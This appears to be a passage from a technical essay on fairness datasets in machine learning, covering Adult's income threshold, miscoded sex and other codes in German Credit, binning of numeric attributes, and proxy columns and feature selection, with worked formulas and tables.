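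The loss of accuracy from the interventions used to achieve demographic parity depended heavily on the cut-off, and was larger near $25,000 than at $50,000. A researcher who had only seen Adult with its usual label would underestimate the loss for many other versions of the same task.

Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Let F(c) be the share of all people with incomes at or below the cut-off c. A constant predictor has an accuracy of

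$$\max\big(F(c), \; 1 - F(c)\big)$$

A method that must satisfy parity can always use the constant predictor, so it never has to lose more accuracy than the gap in accuracy between the original model and that predictor. With the cut-off at $50,000, the gap is only about nine percentage points for the logistic regression. With a cut-off near the median income, the constant predictor is right only about half the time, so satisfying parity could lower a good model's accuracy by much more.

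The gap in the labels matters as well, because it sets the number of errors that even a perfect predictor needs to reach parity. If s is the smaller group's share of the people, and a and b are the two groups, the smallest possible share of errors is

$$s \times \left| F_a(c) - F_b(c) \right|$$

For men and women at the $50,000 cut-off, parity requires misclassifying at least 0.331 × 0.196, or about 6.5%, of the people in the training file. If the cut-off is very low or very high, almost everyone in both groups falls on the same side of it, so the two groups' shares above it are close and parity requires few errors. The number of errors peaks somewhere in between, at a point that depends on how incomes are spread within each group, and there is no reason to assume that $50,000 is a typical cut-off.

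Ding and colleagues found that the trade-offs between fairness criteria also shifted with the cut-off. This makes sense because equal opportunity considers only people whose incomes are actually above the cut-off. When the groups' base rates are close, a model can come near to satisfying both parity and equal opportunity. When they are far apart, a method that predicts high incomes for more women may identify a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. So a claim that pursuing parity also improves equal opportunity might be true at $50,000 and false at $30,000.

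At high cut-offs the results also become less certain. Few people are left with the favourable label, and Ding and colleagues found wider error bars there. Adult already has this problem at $50,000 for its smaller groups. The uncertainty in a true positive rate p depends on the number n of high earners in the group, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A test set of Adult's usual size has roughly 190 Black high earners and about 3,500 White ones. At the true positive rates above, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for Black people and less than 2 for White people, so the 11.5-point gap between the two rates could plausibly be anything from 4 to 19 points. If a higher cut-off halved the number of Black high earners, the margin for Black people would grow to about 10 points.

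Many papers compare interventions on Adult by differences of one or two percentage points in such a gap. Testing the methods on the same people reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but two points among 190 high earners is about four people. Ding and colleagues concluded that the field should stop relying on Adult and built newer tasks, including ACSIncome, to replace it.

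## What can German Credit show?

According to Fabris and colleagues, German Credit's greatest strength is that it comes from real lending decisions. Its weaknesses are how the bank chose the 1,000 loans, what the codes in the file mean, and how little researchers can measure with so few borrowers.

### Which loans are in the table

The loans are from a bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. The bank approved all of them, so the table excludes applicants it rejected. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the sample is stratified, with bad loans heavily oversampled. They make up 30% of the table but were a much smaller share of the bank's lending.

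German Credit includes only approved loans, which limits what a model can learn. A bank would use the model on everyone who applies, including the kinds of people it used to refuse, and the dataset doesn't show whether those people would have repaid. Leaving out refused applicants can also hide discrimination. Suppose loan officers approved women only when they looked very safe, but approved men more readily. The approved women would then repay more often than the approved men, and a researcher would see no sign in the data that the bank had been harder on women.

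The oversampling distorts probabilities. If π is the real share of bad loans at the bank and p is a borrower's chance of being bad as estimated from the table, the borrower's real chance q follows from

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{0.3/0.7}$$

If 5% of the bank's loans went bad, a borrower with an estimated 30% chance of default would have a real chance of only 5%. The gaps between groups would also shrink. In the 700 training rows that Valentim and colleagues used, 59% of borrowers under 25 were good risks, compared with 72% of the others. With 5% bad loans overall, those figures would be about 92% and 95%, so the gap would fall from 13 points to about 3.

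Some fairness measures don't depend on the proportion of bad borrowers. For a given model, the true positive rate uses only good borrowers and the false positive rate uses only bad ones, so adding more bad borrowers changes neither, apart from sampling error. The equal opportunity and equalized odds differences measured on the dataset therefore also apply to the bank's approved loans, with the same caveat. Accuracy and the demographic parity difference use good and bad borrowers together, so they depend on the dataset's artificial 30% share of bad borrowers.

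German Credit lists loan amounts from 250 to 18,424 Deutsche Marks, but UCI describes these figures as the result of an unknown monotonic transformation of the real amounts. They still rank the loans by size, but a listed amount of 2,000 needn't represent a loan twice as large as a listed amount of 1,000. This makes little difference to a decision tree, which only compares amounts with cut-offs. It matters more for logistic regression, which multiplies the amount by a weight. Historians also can't treat the average listed amount as the average that people borrowed.

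### Who are the 310 women?

South German Credit, the corrected version that UCI published in 2019, follows a report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping, who showed that the key to the original file's codes was wrong for many columns. A correct key had been available in German for years. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a supplement to a statistics textbook, reproduces a key that matches the one in a 1996 book by Fahrmeir, Hamerle and Tutz. It also gives each category's share of the 300 bad and 700 good loans, so readers can calculate the counts.

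The most damaging error is in the column that combines sex with marital status. The table compares the key on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's original page with the correct key.

| Code | Original key | Correct key | Borrowers | Good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 30 |
| A92 | Divorced, separated or married women | The same women (106) and single men (204) | 310 | 201 |
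| A93 | Single men | Married or widowed men | 548 | 402 |
| A94 | Married or widowed men | Single women | 92 | 67 |
| A95 | Single women | Not used | 0 | 0 |

Non-single women and single men may share a code because loan officers rated them as equally risky, not because of a mistake. According to the Hamburg document, the numbers in the file are scores based on the judgement of experienced loan officers. If so, whoever prepared the file kept the score and not the category. Nobody can now tell which of the 310 people with this code are women. The key also doesn't list widowed women under any code.

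Researchers who follow the original key find 310 women and 690 men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), for example, counts 109 defaults among the women and 191 among the men, and reports that several of its models are unfair by gender. But two thirds of the people counted as women are men, and 92 of those counted as men are women. Although nobody can sort the individual rows by sex, the Hamburg percentages are enough to compare the totals.

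| Group | Borrowers | Good risks | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women" under the original key | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
| "Men" under the original key | 690 | 499 | 72.3% |
| Women | 198 | 139 | 70.2% |
| Men | 802 | 561 | 70.0% |

The 7.5-point gap between the groups labelled male and female disappears. It came mostly from marital status, since 63% of single men were good risks compared with 73% of married or widowed men. A fairness intervention that narrows this gap mainly helps single men.

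The original key can also hide a real difference between the sexes. Women are 34% of the 310 and 13% of the 690. Suppose a model's predictions depended only on sex and favoured men by a gap of d. The gap that a researcher would measure between the two groups is

$$\left(\frac{106}{310} - \frac{92}{690}\right) d \approx 0.21\,d$$

so a true difference of 10 points would look like 2.

### Why papers still use sex

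*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how 142 publications had used tables of this kind. Of the 22 that used German Credit, 10 reported extracting sex or gender from it. Those publications date from 2021 or earlier. In their 2021 survey, Le Quy and colleagues split the combined column into one for sex and one for marital status. Under the original key, the marital status column is also wrong, because it lists 548 married or widowed men as single.

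*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) still uses sex as the protected attribute on German Credit, more than six years after UCI published the correction. Its method changes how much each training row counts while building a model from many simple rules.

Comparing borrowers coded A92 with everyone else can still test whether an algorithm narrows a gap between two groups, because the algorithm works the same way whatever the groups are called. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem about training error holds for any two groups, and their comparison with older methods is fair if all the methods used the same grouping. But the result is then about two arbitrary groups of borrowers, and the paper should describe them that way. It doesn't show whether the method makes lending fairer to women. Researchers who want a protected attribute in this dataset can use age, which the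 correction leaves unchanged, although they then have to choose a cutoff.

### Which results survive the correction?

Errors in the key to the codes don't affect the accuracy of a program that treats each code as a separate category. If A14 is changed from "no checking account" to "balance of 200 marks or more", the same 394 people remain in the same group and the program makes the same predictions. But if a researcher used the original key to put the categories in order by hand, the order would be wrong, and a model that relied on it could do worse.

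German Credit can't support explanations of a model's predictions. *German Credit Series* (Binder, Pfisterer and Lang, 2020) obtained the counts in the next table from the corrected data. The repayment rates are derived from the Hamburg percentages.

| Column and code | Original key | Correct key | Borrowers | Good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account, A11 | Below 0 marks | No account | 274 | 51% |
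| Checking account, A12 | 0 to 200 marks | No balance or overdrawn | 269 | 61% |
| Checking account, A13 | 200 marks or more, or regular salary | 0 to 200 marks | 63 | 78% |
| Checking account, A14 | No account | 200 marks or more, or regular salary | 394 | 88% |
| Credit history, A30 | No earlier loans, or all repaid | Past delays | 40 | 38% |
| Credit history, A31 | All loans at this bank repaid | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | 49 | 43% |
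| Credit history, A32 | Current loans in order so far | No earlier loans, or all repaid | 530 | 68% |
| Credit history, A33 | Past delays | Current loans in order so far | 88 | 68% |
| Credit history, A34 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | All loans at this bank repaid | 293 | 83% |
| Foreign worker, A201 | Yes | No | 963 | 69% |
| Foreign worker, A202 | No | Yes | 37 | 89% |

Under the original key, people with a critical account are the most reliable group by credit history, and people who had repaid everything are the least reliable. Borrowers with no checking account also seem to be the safest. A researcher who trusted the key might have reported these patterns as surprising findings about consumer credit, or dismissed them as errors by the model. Under the correct key, the patterns match what a loan officer would expect.

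The foreign-worker column is a worse case, because the error reverses a claim about a vulnerable group. Under the original key, 96% of this German bank's borrowers are foreign workers. In a logistic regression that Binder and colleagues trained on 800 of the corrected rows, borrowers who weren't foreign workers had about 3.9 times foreign workers' odds of a bad loan, other things being equal. Someone using the original key would report the opposite, that foreign workers had the higher odds. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since only four of the 37 foreign workers had bad loans. The result also isn't evidence that foreign applicants in general were safer, because the bank may have lent only to those it was surest of.

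A plausible explanation doesn't prove that the key is right, either. In the instalment rate column, 1 means an instalment of 35% of disposable income or more, and 4 means one below 20%. Le Quy and colleagues describe the column only as a number from 1 to 4 that gives the instalment as a percentage of disposable income, so a reader would naturally take 4 to be the heaviest burden. Heavier burdens would then seem to lead to more defaults, because 33% of borrowers with a 4 had bad loans, compared with 25% of those with a 1. With the correct coding, the borrowers with the lightest burdens defaulted more often, perhaps because longer loans have smaller instalments and more time to go wrong.

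### What the 5-to-1 costs imply

Under the dataset's cost table, accepting a bad borrower costs five units and refusing a good one costs one. If a borrower's chance of being bad is p, accepting them costs 5p on average and refusing them costs 1 − p. Accepting is cheaper when

$$5p < 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Most software uses a cut-off of one half instead, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally costly. A lender using that cut-off would accept a borrower with a 40% chance of defaulting, at an average cost of 2 units, when refusing would cost 0.6 units on average.

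The two cut-offs lead to very different decisions even for a rule that uses only the checking account. Only borrowers with code A14 have less than a one-in-six chance of being bad risks (46 of 394, or 12%), so the rule should accept them and refuse everyone else. With a cut-off of one half, it would accept everybody, because even among people with no account slightly more than half were good risks.

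| Rule | Accuracy | Cost per borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 70% | 1.50 |
| Refuse everyone | 30% | 0.70 |
| Accept only code A14 | 60% | 0.58 |

The account rule is ten points less accurate than accepting everyone, but its cost is less than half as high. Its average cost is also fairly close to the 0.535 of the best method in the StatLog comparison, although those methods were tested on loans they had not been trained on. A paper that ranks methods on German Credit by accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which contradicts the dataset's own costs. The fairness measures also depend on the cut-off, since a lender that accepts 40% of borrowers will usually have a different gap in true positive rates between groups than one that accepts 90%.

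I would not treat the cost table as a guide to real lending, though. Refusing everyone costs less than accepting everyone only when more than one in six loans are bad. If 5% were bad, refusing everyone would cost 0.95 units per borrower, compared with 0.25 for accepting everyone. A bank would then do best to accept anyone whose chance of being bad, as estimated from the dataset, was below about 62%. The costs also ignore the size of the loan, and nobody can correct for this because the amounts in the dataset are transformed.

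### How much can 1,000 loans measure?

A model on this dataset has to beat the constant predictor's accuracy of 70%, and a lead of a few points is hard to tell from chance. If a researcher holds out 300 loans for testing and a model is right for 74% of them, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{300}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5 points either way. Comparing the model with the constant predictor on the same 300 people hardly helps. The two disagree only about the borrowers whom the model refuses. Suppose it refuses 60 and is right about 36 of them. It then gains 36 correct predictions and loses 24, which puts it 4 points ahead, and the margin on that lead is still about 5 points.

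Fairness measures are less certain still, because they depend on the smallest group. Valentim and colleagues' 700 rows had 62 good borrowers under 25 and 428 older ones, so a test set of 300 would have about 27 and 183. If the model correctly accepts 80% of the good borrowers in both groups, the margin on the equal opportunity difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{27} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{183}} \approx 0.16$$

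Classifying just one of the 27 young borrowers differently changes their true positive rate by almost 4 points. A model that treats the two age groups identically could therefore easily show a gap of 10 points in one test set, and an intervention that does nothing could seem to remove it.

Cross-validation raises the number of good young borrowers tested to about 89 and cuts the margin of error to roughly 9 percentage points. Repeating the experiment on new random splits, as Asiaee and Aryan did ten times, gives a steadier average but adds no new borrowers. Reducing the margin to 5 points with a single test set would require about 3,100 test loans, roughly three times as many as the whole dataset contains.

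## How does cutting numbers into bins change results?

Age, weekly hours and loan amounts are numbers in the downloaded files, but many researchers replace them with intervals, or bins, before training a model. A 25-year-old and a 34-year-old might both be recorded as "25 to 34", so the model can't use the nine-year difference between them.

Binning affects fairness measures because a model that uses only the binned column has to treat everyone in a bin alike. Suppose a lender accepts the people in some bins and refuses the rest. Each group's acceptance rate is the share of its members in the accepted bins, so the gap between groups a and b is

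$$\sum_{j \in \text{accepted}} \Big( P(X \in B_j \mid A=a) - P(X \in B_j \mid A=b) \Big)$$

where X is the original number and B_j is a bin. Moving a boundary changes the gap if the people who switch bins come mostly from one group. The groups can also differ inside a bin. If a model would have accepted people from age 30 upwards, it now has to accept or refuse everyone from 25 to 34. If the women in that bin are mostly under 30 and the men mostly over it, accepting the whole bin raises the women's rate more than the men's.

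### Sixteen people in four bins

Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, give an example with eight red and eight blue people, sorted by income. Four bins of equal size divide them like this:

| Bin | People, lowest income first | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, red, blue, red | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | blue, blue, red, blue | 1 | 3 |
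| 3 | red, red, blue, blue | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | blue, red, red, blue | 2 | 2 |

A lender that refuses everyone in the lowest bin turns away 37.5% of red people and 12.5% of blue people, a gap of 25 percentage points. If it refuses everyone in the two lowest bins, it turns away four people of each colour and the gap is zero.

A lender with exact incomes would get the same 25-point gap by drawing the line after the fourth person, so the bins don't create it. But that lender could also draw the line after the sixth person and refuse three of each colour, which isn't possible with the equal bins.

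Asudeh and colleagues call a binning unbiased if every group has the same share of every bin as it has of the whole dataset:

$$\frac{|G_l \cap B_j|}{|B_j|} = \frac{|G_l|}{n} \quad \text{for every group } l \text{ and bin } j$$

Here n is the number of people. In the example, half of each bin must be blue, so a boundary can only go where half of the people up to that point are blue, which is after the 6th, 8th, 12th and 14th people. One solution has bins of 6, 2, 4 and 4 people, which are no longer equal in size. If a group's share of a bin may differ from its overall share by up to 0.17, the bins can have 5, 3, 4 and 4 people.

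Binning is usually routine data preparation, but drawing the boundaries to equalise groups is a fairness intervention. Its advantage over interventions that rewrite people's incomes is that the binned values are still true. Asudeh and colleagues say it can't guarantee a fair model. Two columns can each be unbiased and still reveal someone's group in combination, for instance if young women tend to take large loans and older women small ones, while men do the reverse.

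### The test on German Credit

Asudeh and colleagues cut age, loan amount and loan length in German Credit into six equal-sized bins each, with sex as the protected attribute. They found that a group's share of a bin differed from its overall share by up to 25 percentage points for age and about 10 for the other two. They then moved the boundaries to reduce these differences and retrained their models. The table gives the results for logistic regression. The F1 score measures how well the model picks out high-risk loans, and negative gaps mean women fare worse.

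| | Equal-sized bins | Bias reduced by about half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Demographic parity difference | −0.055 | −0.005 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.079 | +0.012 |

A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, produced the same four figures. Asudeh and colleagues conclude that better bins can greatly reduce unfairness with little downside.

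The gap may also have shrunk because the model moved closer to accepting everyone, which would reduce the gap whatever the bins were like. Accepting everyone on this dataset gives 70% accuracy and no gap. The ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates and the difference between them, both reported in the paper, imply that the logistic regression accepted about 88% of men and 82% of women before the change, and about 94% of both afterwards. The lower F1 score is also consistent with this explanation.

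The original gap may also be partly due to chance. The test set appears to have had 300 loans, based on the reported accuracies. If so, and if about 90% of good borrowers were accepted, the 95% margin of error on the equal opportunity difference is about 9 points, which is larger than the 8-point gap that the new bins removed.

In any case, the result can't be about women, because the code that the original key labels female also covers single men.

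The paper's evidence on whether unbiased bins exist is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the groups are called. When loan amounts were split into three bins, about a third of the samples that Asudeh and colleagues drew had no exactly unbiased boundaries. With more bins, this rose to nearly 60%. Allowing a deviation of 3 points always gave a solution, usually with bins of almost equal size.

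### A ready-made version of Adult

Some researchers use bins that somebody else chose. The fairness toolkit AI Fairness 360 can load Adult in more than one form. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes the toolkit's standard preparation as one-hot encoding the categorical columns and dropping rows with missing values. Age stays a number in that version. Several of the toolkit's tutorials use a separate function that produces a much coarser table.

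This function rounds age down to the decade and puts everyone aged 70 or over in one group. It also merges the lowest education levels, from no schooling to ninth grade, into one group and the highest, from bachelor's degrees to doctorates, into another. Apart from the label, it keeps only age, education, sex and race, with race recorded as white or non-white. That leaves 7 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 252 possible combinations, so a model can give at most 252 different scores to Adult's 48,842 people.

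The toolkit's developers adapted the function from code for a 2017 paper by Calmon and colleagues, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. The paper's method needs coarse groups because it calculates a probability for changing each combination of values into each other combination, which becomes impractical when there are many combinations. Researchers who use the same table to test a decision tree don't need coarse groups for this reason.

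The merged education group shows what the bins can do. In Adult's training file, the share of people with incomes above $50,000 rises steeply within it:

| Highest qualification | People | Above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 5,355 | 41% |
| Master's degree | 1,723 | 56% |
| Professional degree | 576 | 73% |
| Doctorate | 413 | 74% |
| All four merged | 8,067 | 48% |

A model could use only education and predict the more common income label at each level. With separate levels, it predicts a high income for the 2,712 people with more than a bachelor's degree, who are 9.2% of the men and 6.6% of the women. With the levels merged, high incomes are in the minority, so it predicts a low income for everyone. The demographic parity difference falls from 2.6 points to zero only because everyone gets the same prediction.

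A real model on this table can also use age, so the effect would be smaller. Still, a paper that says only that it used "Adult from AI Fairness 360" leaves out information readers need, because if the bins have already removed part of the gap, an intervention has less left to remove.

### Where to cut age

When the binned column is the protected attribute, the bins determine which people are compared. Much early fairness research could handle only two groups. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) measured discrimination by the demographic parity difference between two groups, so they had to split any numeric protected attribute in two. In a dataset of American communities, they split the column for the share of Black residents at 0.06.

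On German Credit, most researchers cut age at 25. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) trace this choice to a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders. They report that the paper found the most discrimination when borrowers were split at 25, and they use the same cut to examine a "potential worst case".

Choosing the age cut-off with the largest gap is a sensible way to stress-test an intervention, but a poor way to estimate how differently young and old borrowers repaid. The gap at each cut-off is partly real and partly chance, and choosing the largest tends to pick a cut-off where chance widened it. If age had nothing to do with repayment, a researcher who tried every cut-off with at least a tenth of the borrowers on each side would still find a gap that looked significant at the 5% level between a third and a half of the time.

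The gap on German Credit is probably not just a result of searching through many age cut-offs. It is about four standard errors wide when 25-year-olds count as young, and about three would be enough to allow for trying all the cut-offs. The gap is probably exaggerated, though, so a new sample of loans from the same bank would likely show a smaller one at 25.

Later researchers have applied the cut-off for counting borrowers as young, chosen for German Credit's 1,000 loans from the 1970s, to other data. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) tests interventions on German Credit and on a set of consumer loans from a different lender. In the consumer loans, the link between age and default suggested a split at 23, but the paper uses 25 to keep its results comparable with other studies.

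Papers that share the cut-off can still disagree about 25-year-olds. Le Quy and colleagues count them as young, while papers that follow Feldman and colleagues often count them as old. Other papers treat people at both ends of the age range as the protected group. Elzayn and Goldin compare borrowers aged 25 to 60 with all others, a grouping that *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) had used earlier. The labels in the 2021 paper's table of counts seem to be swapped, and the figures below correct for this. The first row uses the 700 training loans from Valentim and colleagues, and the other rows use all 1,000 loans.

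| Protected group | Size | Good risks in the group | Good risks among the others | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 105 of 700 | 59% | 72% | 13 | 0.82 |
| 25 or under | 190 of 1,000 | 58% | 73% | 15 | 0.79 |
| Under 25 or over 60 | 194 of 1,000 | 63% | 72% | 8 | 0.89 |

The labels pass the 80% threshold in the first and last rows but narrowly fail it in the middle one. Adding the over-60s to the under-25s narrows the gap from 13 points to 8 because the over-60s repaid more reliably, which raises the group's average.

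Elzayn and Goldin's main result makes it possible to work out how much this matters for a model. It applies to calibrated models, meaning that among people given a 70% chance of repaying, 70% do repay. For such a model, they prove that

$$\delta_B + \delta_C = MSE \times \big( P(G=1 \mid Y=1) - P(G=1 \mid Y=0) \big)$$

where G is 1 for the protected group and MSE is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. On the left, δ_B is a weighted sum of the gaps in scores between groups with the same true outcome, and δ_C is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcomes between groups with the same score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

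Borrowers outside the 25 to 60 age range make up 17.6% of the good risks and 23.7% of the bad ones, a difference of 6.1 points. For borrowers aged 25 or under, the difference is 11.0 points. This difference depends only on the age grouping and the labels, so two researchers with equally accurate models would find totals that differ by a factor of 1.8 just because they grouped ages differently.

Dividing people into two groups can also hide differences within each group. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that comparing people under 30 with people over 60 might show no discrimination even if people aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) uses three age bins of equal width on German Credit. Its random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, rates as good 68% of borrowers aged up to 37, 75% of those aged 38 to 56 and 72% of the oldest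 group. The paper suggests a possible slight advantage for the middle-aged, which a single cut between young and old would miss. The differences are small for a dataset of this size.

### Keeping age as a number

*Fair Forests* (Raff, Sylvester and Mills, 2018) introduced an early way to treat age as a protected attribute without cutting it into bins. An ordinary decision tree is built from the questions that best separate the labels. *Fair Forests* subtracts a penalty from a question's score if the question also separates people by the protected attribute. The penalty works for numeric age as well as for two age groups.

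They also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on one cut-off, the maximum discrimination:

$$\max_t \left| \operatorname{mean}(\hat{Y} \mid \text{age} < t) - \operatorname{mean}(\hat{Y} \mid \text{age} \ge t) \right|$$

On German Credit, a single decision tree that protected age as two groups, split at 25, had a maximum discrimination of 0.0216. A tree that protected age as a number reduced this to 0.0054, and it also had a smaller gap between the two groups (0.0047 compared with 0.0082). Raff and colleagues explain that a tree that only has to be fair across the split at 25 can still treat people aged 21 to 24, or 26 to 30, differently from others.

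The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment hardly tests it. The two trees were right for 69.9% and 69.6% of borrowers, slightly below the 70% from accepting everyone, and must have refused very few people. The forests built from such trees scored exactly 70% and showed no gap under either treatment of age, as a model that accepted everyone would. The new measure also has the same upward bias as the cut at 25, because it searches for the largest gap.

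### Bins in a fairness audit

Bins can also hide a fault from someone checking a finished model. Debelak (2026) showed this in *FairTree* by planting known faults in a model trained on Adult. He trained a random forest that was right for 85.5% of the test set, then added 0.35 to its predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise to its predictions for people working more than 55 hours a week.

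FairTree looks for groups in which a model's errors differ from its errors elsewhere. One version sorts people by age and adds up their errors in that order:

$$W(t) = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt \rfloor} \left( R_{(i)} - \bar{R} \right)$$

R is the prediction minus the truth, and R̄ is its average over all n people. The standard deviation σ̂ puts the sum on a common scale, and t is the fraction of people added so far. If the errors are unrelated to age, the sum stays near zero. If predictions for young people are too high, the sum rises until the overprediction ends and then falls, so its peak marks the age where the model's behaviour changes. A peak above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

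With exact ages and hours, FairTree detected both planted faults. When Debelak put the two columns into ten-year bins, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine, an older auditing program that needs categories, missed both faults on the binned data and reported men as the problem group.

Binning weakens the audit because it dilutes an error that affects only part of a bin. If half the people in a bin from 20 to 29 are under 25, and only they have an error of 0.35, the average error for the bin is 0.175, and the binned data don't show which half it came from. The effect depends on where the fault is. A fault that ended at 30 would have lined up with the edge of that bin, and binning would have weakened the audit much less.

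FairTree's change from 25 to 35 is better evidence against binning than SliceLine's failure, because only the data changed. In Debelak's simulations, SliceLine correctly identified a fault linked to a binned age column in just 2% of datasets, but it also never identified one linked to a column with eight natural categories, so binning is clearly not its only problem.

### When bins are reasonable

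Comparing people by age requires some grouping, especially in a small dataset. German Credit's borrowers are aged 19 to 75, with an average of fewer than 18 people per year of age. The share of good risks among 18 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so a separate figure for each year would be mostly noise.

Bins can also help a model. Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so its score can only rise or fall steadily with age. With a separate yes-or-no column for each age bin, the model can give middle-aged people the highest score. A decision tree gains less because it already sets its own cut-offs during training.

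Asudeh and colleagues list noise, interpretability and privacy as further reasons for binning. If people round their weekly hours to the nearest five, binning loses little real information. But it doesn't remove errors near a boundary, where a mistake of one hour can put someone in a different bin. Some methods require categories, as Calmon and colleagues' did.

A researcher can bin ages for any of these reasons without choosing the boundaries by the size of the gap or discarding the original column. They can fix the bins before looking at the results, repeat the comparison with a few other boundaries, and train on binned ages while keeping the exact ages to audit the model.

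## How does the choice of columns change results?

A researcher can delete the sex column so that a model doesn't use it. This usually leaves much of the gap between men and women in place, because other columns, called proxies, contain some of the same information.

### What "relationship" gives away

One row in the Hugging Face copy of Adult describes a 36-year-old manager. The gender column contains "Male", and the relationship column, which gives the person's place in the household, contains "Husband". Even without the gender column, "Husband" identifies the manager as a man.

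The relationship column has six values. In Adult's training file, men and women are distributed across them as follows:

| Relationship | Men | Women | Above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,192 | 1 | 45% |
| Wife | 2 | 1,566 | 48% |
| Not in family | 4,430 | 3,875 | 10% |
| Own child | 2,823 | 2,245 | 1% |
| Unmarried | 792 | 2,654 | 6% |
| Other relative | 551 | 430 | 4% |

"Husband" and "wife" cover 45% of the people and match the recorded sex in all but three cases.

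This column alone can reproduce most of the income gap. Suppose a model gives everyone a score equal to the share of high earners among people with the same relationship value. The average score of group a is then

$$\sum_r P(R=r \mid A=a)\; P(Y=1 \mid R=r)$$

where R is the relationship value. The average is about 30% for men and 13% for women. This 17-point gap is almost nine tenths of the gap in the labels, although the model never had the sex column.

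*Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) treats the relationship column as a proxy for sex because some of its values are gendered words. A column can also produce a gap in scores between men and women without revealing anyone's sex. If a researcher replaced both "husband" and "wife" with "spouse", the gap in average scores would still be about 18 points, because spouses often have high incomes in Adult and a much larger share of the men than of the women are spouses.

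Marital status contains much of the same information. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) lists being a husband and having a spouse in the armed forces as the two attributes most correlated with sex in Adult. The second is almost certainly a mistake for having a civilian spouse, because only 23 people in the training file have a spouse in the armed forces. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) treats marital status as a protected attribute. In its experiments, rebalancing the training data for one protected attribute tended to shrink the gaps for the others too, as one would expect if these columns partly contain the same information.

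### What automatic rules keep

Many researchers let a program choose the columns. A common method scores each column by how strongly it is linked to the label and keeps those with the highest scores. The scores don't account for a column's link to the protected attribute, so the method can discard sex and keep a proxy for it.

In Adult's training file, after one-hot encoding, the correlation with high income is 0.40 for being a husband, 0.22 for being male and 0.12 for being a wife. Wives have high incomes slightly more often than husbands, but there are so few of them that the column's correlation is low. A rule that kept only columns with a correlation above 0.3 would keep "husband" and drop "wife" and sex. If the model then used only the "husband" column, it would score wives like unmarried people, and the gap in average scores between men and women would grow to about 21 points, more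 than the gap in the labels. A rule that also penalised overlap between columns might drop relationship, because marital status already contains most of its information.

Earlier studies had suggested that using more columns can make models fairer and that selecting a subset often makes them less fair. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested how far such advice holds. They compared dropping the protected attribute with three selection rules from scikit-learn, a widely used software library:

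- SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring columns. They set it to remove at most half.
- SelectPercentile keeps the top 10% of columns by default. Their version of Adult has ten columns, so this leaves only one.
- SelectFpr keeps every column whose link with the label is significant at the 5% level. The "false positive rate" in its name refers to this significance test, not to the model's errors.

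The next table gives the change in the equal opportunity difference on six real datasets. A plus sign means that the gap grew.

| Dataset and protected attribute | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile | Dropping the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| COMPAS, race | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Bank Marketing, age | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
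| Law School, sex | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Student, sex | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Heart Disease, sex | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.05 |

The selection rules barely changed the gap on Adult but widened it on COMPAS. Dropping the protected attribute narrowed the gap on five datasets and widened it on Heart Disease, which has only 297 rows.

The paper also reports changes in accuracy, but 19 of the 24 are the same size as the change in the gap, which suggests a copying error. By these figures, dropping the sex column from Adult lowered accuracy by 9 points without changing the F1 score for finding high earners. A 9-point loss would lower a typical logistic regression to the accuracy of the constant predictor, which finds no high earners.

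In their main experiment, Monjezi and colleagues tested whether the effects would hold on slightly different data. They inferred a causal graph for each dataset, a diagram of which columns influence which. They couldn't tell from the data which way some arrows should point, such as the one between sex and occupation in Adult, so they generated new data from several versions of the graph and rejected samples too unlike the original. They trained models on the generated data, scored them on test data, and searched for pairs of datasets on which the same rule had opposite effects. The table gives the lowest and highest changes they list for Adult.

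| Rule | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectKBest | −0.08 to +0.23 | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.01 |
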